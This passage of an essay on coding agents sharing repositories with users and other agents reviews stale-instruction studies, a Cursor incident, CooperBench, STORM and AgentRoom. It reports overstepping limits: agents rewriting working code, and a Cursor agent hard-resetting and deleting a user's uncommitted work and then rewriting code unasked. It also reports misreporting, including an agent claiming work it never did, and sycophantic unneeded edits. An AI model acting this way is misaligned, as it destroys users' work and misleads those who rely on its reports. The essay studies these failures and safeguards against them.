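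A sharper test would keep the repository and the request the same and vary only what the user has seen. In one version, the developer never noticed that the setting had moved. In the other, she approved the move an hour ago and still asks for the session length in `config.py`, so the agent should check whether she wants it moved back. A model that responds only to the wording of the request would treat both cases the same way.

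### Mistaken requests in working repositories

In some recent experiments, the agent edits code instead of describing a solution, which is closer to real work. *Stale Instruction Files Override the Code in Coding Agents* (2026) studies beliefs that developers have written down in `AGENTS.md`, a file of standing instructions for coding agents that describes the project as its author understood it at the time. When the file no longer matched the code, agents mostly followed the file. In 20 of 80 runs, the command-line version of Codex rewrote working code to match the file, removing a median of 198 lines, and the project's original tests then failed in 17 of those 20. Claude Code never rewrote existing code, but its choices rarely matched that code.

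One added sentence raised the share of choices that matched the code from about 4% to 91.4%, and Codex stopped rewriting existing code. Evidently, the agents could already work out what the code was doing. But such a rule, like the rule against reverting other people's edits, treats every case the same. If the team has just decided on a new design and updated the file first, the code is out of date, not the file. An agent could often tell which is out of date by checking in Git which changed last.

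Users also complain about code that works. According to *Thinking-in-Bets at Test Time Reduces Sycophantic Revisions in LLM Agents* (2026), agents made unnecessary edits after 56–80% of mistaken complaints, depending on the model. When they recorded what they had tested before reading the complaint, the range fell to 23–50%. This record separates the agent's evidence from the user's belief and gives the agent grounds to ask for a failing case. The agents could still accept valid bug reports about parts they hadn't finished, whereas a policy of standing firm failed on these reports.

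*Coding Agents Don't Know When to Act* (2026) tests outdated requests in isolation by giving the agent a bug report after somebody has already fixed the bug. In the easiest version, the fix is the last commit in the Git history. In the hardest, there is no history, and the agent has to set up the software itself before it can run any tests.

All of this is still far from an agent that works beside someone for hours. A BASIS task has at most ten turns of history, all written in advance, and the model only proposes a solution. A live agent's job would be easier in one way, because it could run `dbshell` and quickly check what the command passes to `psql`. But nobody would tell it which of the user's hundreds of assumptions were out of date, or prompt it to think about them. Her beliefs would also change whenever she opened a file or read a message, mostly without the agent seeing it. After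 compaction, the agent might no longer remember what it had told her.

A harness could log which files the user has opened and which messages have appeared on her screen, but not which ones she has read and understood. The agent often doesn't need to know this. If it replies, "The session length is now in `settings.py`, and I've set it to 30 there," the reply corrects her belief if she missed the move, and otherwise takes a few seconds to read.

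## Recording who changed what: STORM and AgentRoom

A harness could log who changed each file. Without such a log, agents can destroy each other's work and people can blame the wrong program for it, as happened in two cases from 2026.

James_Prejsnar (2026) describes one of them in *Agent parallel subagents overwrite dirty worktree / destructive git recovery wastes tokens*, a post on the user forum of the code editor Cursor. He had asked Cursor's agent to reorganise a Java application and not to stop until everything was done. His folder already contained many uncommitted changes. The agent started several subagents at once, and they overwrote one another's edits. Its attempts at recovery reportedly included a hard reset and a cleanup that deletes files Git isn't tracking. These attempts wiped out the user's earlier work and the project's written policies for AI agents, which nobody had committed.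 The agent then started rewriting the lost code without asking him how to proceed.

A reply on Cursor's behalf blames the lack of coordination over which files each subagent could write to in their shared working tree, and a setting called Auto-Run that let the agent run terminal commands without approval. Among other precautions, the reply recommends a separate worktree for each task. That would have kept the subagents out of the user's folder but hidden his uncommitted changes from them, because a new worktree starts from a commit.

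The other case began on 29 March 2026, when mthwsjc_ (2026), in *Claude Code runs Git reset –hard origin/main against project repo*, reported that Anthropic's coding agent was wiping out uncommitted work every ten minutes. The next day, the blogger Bob (2026) repeated this as fact in *The Invisible Git Bomb in Your AI Coding Agent* and called the evidence thorough. Git's *reflog*, a local log of every movement of a branch, had more than 95 entries at exact ten-minute intervals. Anyone could reproduce the loss by editing a file and waiting. Monitoring had found only Claude Code at work, with no separate Git program.

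The resets came from a tool that the developer who reported them had built himself and was running for testing. Whenever its configuration pointed to a local folder, the tool hard-reset that folder in every cycle. The log entries had correctly shown that something was resetting the repository on a timer, but the developer had identified Claude Code only by elimination. His monitoring checked for other programs every tenth of a second, so it could miss a fast Git command. A commenter called Jarred investigated and found no code in Claude Code that did this, but he wrongly thought the developer had probably scheduled the resets through Claude.

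Each reflog entry includes a name and an email address, but Git normally takes both from the user's settings. A reset by the tool, by Claude Code or by the developer himself would therefore have appeared under the same name. In *Cursor IDE silently runs git stash + git reset HEAD*, Dmitry_Razumovskiy made a similar accusation against Cursor. The reply was that Cursor's checkpoints use neither command, which rules out checkpoints as the cause but doesn't identify who or what ran the commands.

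### Pairs of agents that can talk but not look

*CooperBench* (Khatua, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tests whether agents can do without a record of changes if they can tell each other what they are doing. It uses 652 programming tasks from 12 open-source libraries. In each task, two agents are given one feature each, and both features require changes to related code. The agents work in separate copies of the repository and can message each other at any time. The researchers then merge the two sets of changes and run the tests for both features. They wrote joint solutions beforehand, so they knew the features were compatible.

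Pairs of agents running GPT-5 or Claude Sonnet 4.5 succeeded in about 25% of the tasks, roughly half the rate of a single agent building both features. The single agent had the advantage of reading both descriptions, while each paired agent could learn about the other feature only from messages. Both models date from 2025, so current ones may do better.

Agents spent up to a fifth of their steps on messages, which reduced merge conflicts but made no significant difference to success. The conflict rate was 29.4% when the first message included a plan, compared with 51.5% otherwise. Agents that avoided conflicts also mentioned more line numbers. They had agreed on who would edit which lines, but this doesn't ensure that the two pieces of code work together. In one case, the agents divided up the lines correctly but never discussed which parameter values to use.

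To find out why pairs failed, the researchers read 50 failed runs. In 42%, one agent had clearly announced its work, but the other carried on as though that work didn't exist. For example, one agent said exactly where it would insert a set of global filters. Its partner planned to call the function that returns them, but then wrote its own code as if the filters wouldn't be there. In another 32%, an agent didn't do what it had promised. One said it would add a check at lines 100–104 and later reported it finished, but the check was missing from the merged code. Its partner couldn't have found this out, because it had no access to the first agent's copy of the code.

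The researchers assigned these causes by judgment, and a transcript can't show whether an agent forgot its partner's message or remembered it and failed to use it. They suspect training contributes, because models learn to verify claims, and in this setup an agent that looks for its partner's function in its own copy finds nothing.

On 46 of the tasks, evidently easier ones, adding agents lowered the success rate from 68.6% with two to 46.5% with three and 30.0% with four. Some decline is expected if each agent brings another feature that has to work, but the drop was larger than independent failures would produce. In that case, a 68.6% success rate for two agents would imply about 47% for four. If agents can't keep track of work they only hear about, an obvious alternative is to let them work on the same files and have the software check what each has seen.

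### Refusing to save over an unseen change

*Orchestral AI* (Roman and Roman, 2026) describes a framework for building agents whose editing tool has about the simplest version of such a check. The tool won't edit a file that the agent hasn't read in the current conversation. When the agent reads a file, the tool stores a *hash*, a short fingerprint computed from the contents. If the hash has changed by the time the agent tries to edit the file, the tool blocks the edit and returns an error with an instruction to reread the file. The error message includes the times of the last reading and the modification, but not who modified the file.

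This would stop an agent from overwriting the developer's 5 in `config.py` with an old copy of the file. A hash is also more reliable than a modification time, since a wrong clock can't change it. But the check covers only the file being edited. If the agent writes a login fix in `login.py` that relies on 30-minute sessions, Orchestral accepts it, because nobody else has changed `login.py`. Roman and Roman report no experiments on how much damage the checks prevent.

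STORM, the system by Liu and colleagues, also checks the files that an edit depends on. Every file has a version number, which starts at 1 and goes up by one with each save. When an agent reads a file, STORM gives it the contents and the version number, and keeps a list $S$ of what the agent has seen. It accepts a save only if

$$v_g^{\text{seen}} = v_g^{\text{now}} \quad \text{for every file } g \text{ in } S$$

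If the target file (the one being saved) has changed, that is a *direct conflict*. If another file on the list has changed, it is a *stale dependency*. In both cases STORM refuses the save and returns the target file's current contents, along with a list of any other files that have changed. After a direct conflict, it also shows what changed in the target file. Databases have long used a similar method, called optimistic concurrency control, which lets everyone work without waiting and intervenes only when a conflict occurs.

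Liu and colleagues tested STORM only with agents. In the following example, the developer's editor also saves through STORM, and the agent's own saves update its list.

| Step | What happens | `config.py` | `login.py` | Agent has seen |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | The agent reads both files. | 1 | 1 | 1 and 1 |
| 2 | The developer changes the 30 to 5. | 2 | 1 | 1 and 1 |
| 3 | The agent tries to save its fix in `login.py`. STORM refuses. | 2 | 1 | 1 and 1 |
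| 4 | The agent rereads `config.py`, adapts its fix and saves it. | 2 | 2 | 2 and 2 |
| 5 | The developer rewords an error message in `login.py`. | 2 | 3 | 2 and 2 |
| 6 | The agent tries to add a limit on login attempts there. STORM refuses and returns the new text. | 2 | 3 | 2 and 3 |
| 7 | The agent adds the limit to the new text and saves it. | 2 | 4 | 2 and 4 |

Step 3 is a stale dependency and step 6 a direct conflict. Orchestral would have caught only the conflict in step 6.

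The example also shows a problem with treating a user as one more writer. After STORM refuses an agent's write, it briefly reserves the file for that agent, so that two agents don't keep invalidating each other's work. If the developer wanted to correct her error message again just after step 6, she would presumably have to wait for the agent. That is fair between two agents of equal standing, but a user could reasonably object to waiting.

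In reality, her editor would write straight to the disk. STORM can't refuse changes that bypass its editing tool, such as hers or those made by shell commands, and detects them only afterwards by comparing files. In the Cursor user's case, it would have refused the subagents' overlapping edits, but it couldn't have refused a hard reset, which also bypasses the tool.

STORM also refuses some harmless edits. Two agents working on different functions in the same file block each other. Under the strict rule, an agent that has read fifty files can't save anything until it has caught up with changes to all fifty, so refusals are more likely in long tasks.

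### STORM against separate working copies

Liu and colleagues compared STORM with a single agent and with a team whose members each had their own worktree. In the main benchmark, agents write the missing code for 16 Python projects whose tests have been left in place. Both STORM and the worktree team use a manager agent to divide the work among up to four "engineer" agents. In each cell below, the first figure is the average percentage of tests passed per project, and the second is the percentage of all tests passed, which depends mostly on the largest projects.

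| Model | One agent | Separate worktrees | STORM |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 66.4 / 20.7 | 63.8 / 24.6 | 82.5 / 46.2 |
| Qwen 3.6 Plus | 75.3 / 34.0 | 57.4 / 16.7 | 70.5 / 61.4 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 65.2 / 26.8 | 44.0 / 18.5 | 63.2 / 32.3 |

STORM beat separate worktrees with every model. Its results against a single agent were mixed, since Qwen and DeepSeek averaged better per project when working alone. Qwen's large gain in the second figure probably comes mainly from one project, `babel`, where it went from 3.6% to 74.2%.

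In a second test, where agents write the code for published research papers, STORM had the highest average score with all three models. Separate worktrees still scored higher on some papers, especially those where each subtask had its own files, so isolation did no harm. On one such paper, Sonnet scored 98.2 with worktrees and 72.8 with STORM.

STORM also requires each engineer to put a one-line comment above every block it writes, with its name and the block's purpose, such as `# engineer_1: validate numeric inputs before summing`. The others should leave the comment and the block alone unless their task requires a change. Without these comments, Sonnet's scores with STORM fell from 82.5 to 70.9 and from 46.2 to 26.6, the latter barely above the 24.6 for separate worktrees. The comments therefore appear to account for more of the advantage over worktrees than the rest of STORM, including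 the version check, although the paper gives no measure of how much scores vary between runs.

If that result holds up, agents benefit from knowing who wrote something and why, as well as that it changed. Refusing saves based on outdated files can't replace this knowledge. In nearly all the failed STORM runs, automatic indicators showed that agents had changed files outside their assignment and that several tasks had altered the same file. STORM had accepted these saves because each was based on current files, but the resulting code didn't fit together.

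Unlike the pairs in CooperBench, STORM's teams improved as they grew. Sonnet's average per project rose from 71.3 with at most two engineers to 87.1 with at most eight, while the total cost rose from $199 to $429. The manager probably helps, because it puts closely connected files into one assignment and uses fewer engineers on simple projects.

### Merging every edit

Another approach is to accept all edits and merge them automatically. *AgentRoom* (Cho and Lee, 2026) does this with a *conflict-free replicated data type* (CRDT), a data structure that many collaborative text editors use. A CRDT lets several people edit their own copies of a text at the same time and guarantees that the copies are identical once each has received all the edits.

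A CRDT gives every character its own permanent label, so that edits produce the same text in whichever order they arrive. Suppose two writers start with the word "cat", and one adds an "s" at the end while the other adds "the " at the beginning. If the software stores the first edit as "insert an s after the third character" and applies it second, the result is "thes cat". With labels, the edit becomes "insert an s after this particular t", and the result is "the cats" in either order. If two writers insert text at the same point, every copy uses the same fixed rule to decide which insertion comes first.

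The guarantee covers the characters in the file but not their meaning. Suppose the developer replaces the 30 in `config.py` with 5 while an agent replaces it with 60. Both edits delete the 30, and both insertions remain, so the line sets the session length to 560 or 605 minutes. The program runs, but sessions last over nine hours, which neither writer wanted.

Other merges don't run at all. Suppose two agents each replace the line `def login(user):`, which begins the login function. One wants to pass in a limit on attempts and the other a security token. The merged file has both new lines above the old body:

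```
def login(user, limit):
def login(user, token):
    return check(user)
```

Python rejects this file because the first function has no body. The CRDT guarantees that all copies match, so every copy now contains the broken code. AgentRoom's bracket check doesn't catch the error because the brackets balance.

Cho and Lee therefore add tools with which agents can coordinate before they write. An agent can claim a file, release it, look up what the others are doing, and send or read messages. If another agent already holds the file, the tool refuses the claim. How often two agents would otherwise choose the same file can be estimated by assuming that each of $N$ agents picks at random from $K$ files:

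$$P(\text{collision}) = 1 - \prod_{k=0}^{N-1}\left(1 - \frac{k}{K}\right)$$

With two agents and five files, the probability is 20%. With four agents, it is already 81%.

A claim doesn't lock the file, so an agent can write to it anyway. In one run, an agent repaired a faulty line in a colleague's file because it was blocking all the tests, and apologised in the message log. Strict locks would have prevented this repair. Across 65 runs, those in which agents changed at least one unclaimed file scored somewhat higher than the others (0.67 against 0.58 on a scale from 0 to 1). This correlation gives no support for enforcing the procedure more strictly, though it doesn't show that ignoring the procedure helps.

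Ordinary messages are also not enough for claiming files. In a run with four agents, two announced within seconds of each other that they would write the same two files. Each noticed the clash and gave up both files, so for a while no agent was responsible for them.

### What the shared folder contributes

The main comparison uses one task, a financial ledger of at least 15 files, with Claude Sonnet 4.6. Another Sonnet model scored the code from 0 to 1, with 6 to 32 runs per condition. The researchers later started each finished program and checked how many of ten functions, such as creating an account, worked.

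| Condition | Score | Working functions |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Two agents with all of AgentRoom | 0.669 | 5.06 |
| Two agents, shared folder and instructions to cooperate | 0.588 | 4.70 |
| Two agents, shared folder only | 0.575 | 4.91 |
| One agent | 0.544 | 3.67 |
| Two agents in separate folders, merged afterwards | 0.456 | 1.00 |
| Agents working one after another in three phases | 0.333 | 1.46 |

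Cho and Lee conclude that coordination makes the difference, rather than the merging of text. The scores lend this some support, but with so few runs, the effect of adding the tools could be zero. The number of working functions supports it even less, since a shared folder alone raised that number from 3.67 to 4.91 and everything else in AgentRoom added only 0.15. Being able to see the other agent's files seems to have helped more than being able to claim them.

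In the separate-folders setup, when both agents had written a file with the same name, the researchers kept the later one, so the second agent's main server file replaced the first agent's. Git would have reported a conflict, so the poor result for separate folders isn't a fair measure of Git worktrees.

AgentRoom's clearest success is that pairs of agents gave up less often than single agents. Across four tasks and three models, single agents gave up after producing little more than a stub in 40 of 131 runs (31%), compared with 5 of 94 (5%) for pairs. Part of this reduction would occur without any coordination, because a pair fails this way only if both agents give up. If each agent gave up independently 31% of the time, both would do so in about 9% of runs, not far above the observed 5%. Quality was also highest with two agents and fell with three and four.

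AgentRoom's agents worked in one folder, and the archived runs don't record which agent made each edit. Cho and Lee could count changes to files that no agent had claimed, but they couldn't determine how often one agent had edited a file claimed by another.

### What an agent needs to know about other writers

An agent that represents the user and other agents as separate parties needs five kinds of information about them. Each kind is necessary because two situations can be identical in the other four and still require different actions.

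The agent needs a separate *identity* for each writer. When the developer asks it to undo its changes, it has to remove its own lines and keep hers, and it can't tell from a version number who wrote which lines. It also needs to know the *version seen*. If it learns that the developer edited `config.py` at eleven, it still needs to know whether its own copy dates from before or after that edit.

*Ownership or authority* determines who may decide about a change. Suppose a second agent has altered the login function. If the developer told it to, the first agent should adapt its work to the new version. If the second agent acted on its own initiative, the first can ask the developer to choose. The second agent made the edit in both cases, so the first agent needs to know more than who made it. The developer outranks both agents and can overrule either one's claim to a file.

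Information about *work in progress* prevents an agent from repairing something that isn't finished. Suppose the developer renames a function in `login.py`, saves the file and starts updating the six other files that call it. The tests fail for the next five minutes. Even an agent with a current copy might restore the old name unless it knows she is still making the change. She may also have unsaved lines, which don't have a version number yet.

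Finally, the agent needs to know the *purpose* of a change, because the study of designers showed that the same edit can be a correction, an experiment or an example to follow.

| | Orchestral | STORM | AgentRoom |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Identity | no | agents only, in comments | agents only, in claims and messages |
| Version seen | yes, for the file being edited | yes, for every file read | no |
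| Ownership or authority | no | the manager assigns files, but agents can stray | agents claim files, but others can still write |
| Work in progress | no | only the manager has an overview | yes, for agents |
| Purpose | no | one line per block | only if an agent mentions it |

None of the three systems identifies the user as a writer. Roman and Roman cite simultaneous editing by people and agents as a reason for their check, but the check detects a user's edit only as a changed hash. In STORM and AgentRoom, an agent could infer, again by elimination, that an unsigned change is the user's, but this fails if another agent omits its signing comment.

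Another weakness of STORM's comments is that they are ordinary text. An agent can copy a block along with someone else's name, or rewrite the code and leave the old comment above it. It would be safer for the harness to record the author at each save, since it can identify which agent called the editing tool. The agents could still supply the purpose of the change, which the harness can't determine.

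A harness could include the user without requiring her to learn a new procedure. If it were connected to her editor, it could record her saves under her name and treat every file with unsaved changes as claimed by her. An agent that tried to edit such a file would get a message that she is working on it. Nobody has tested this in the three systems, and the harness would miss changes she makes with other programs.

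### An agent with its user's name

Even a good record is of limited use if the agent works under the user's own account. The operating system then can't distinguish a file the agent saved from one the user saved, and Git puts the user's name on the agent's commits unless configured otherwise.

The agent also inherits all the user's permissions, so it can delete whatever she can. She can't withdraw its access to a server without changing her own. Colleagues who see her name on a commit may assume that she wrote the code or at least read it.

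The agent can be misled too. If it guesses at a new password rule, commits it, and loses track of this after compaction, it may later check Git to see who wrote the line. Git lists the developer as the author, so the agent has apparently good evidence that the rule was her decision.

Giving each agent its own account and its own name in Git would remove most of this confusion. The accounts can then have narrower permissions, and a tool that resets a folder every ten minutes appears in the log under its own name. The record also needs to show whom each agent acted for, because if ten people use agents on the project, "agent 3" is as uninformative as the user's own name.

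A common Git convention records part of this. The commit keeps the developer as author and adds a "Co-Authored-By" line with the model's name. Colleagues can see from this that an agent was involved, but not which lines it wrote, and the convention doesn't cover uncommitted edits. Claude Code can also add a link to the agent's session, where anyone with access can look up what the user asked for. That request is often the best available evidence of why the change was made.

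A harness can use its own records to identify an agent's commits even when Git shows the same author name on every commit. In auto mode, Claude Code now blocks an agent from amending a commit it didn't make in the current session, which requires only a list of the commits the agent has made. It also blocks hard resets and similar commands unless the user has asked to discard local work. Extending the commit rule to uncommitted edits would require a record of the agent's own changes, which a selective undo also needs.
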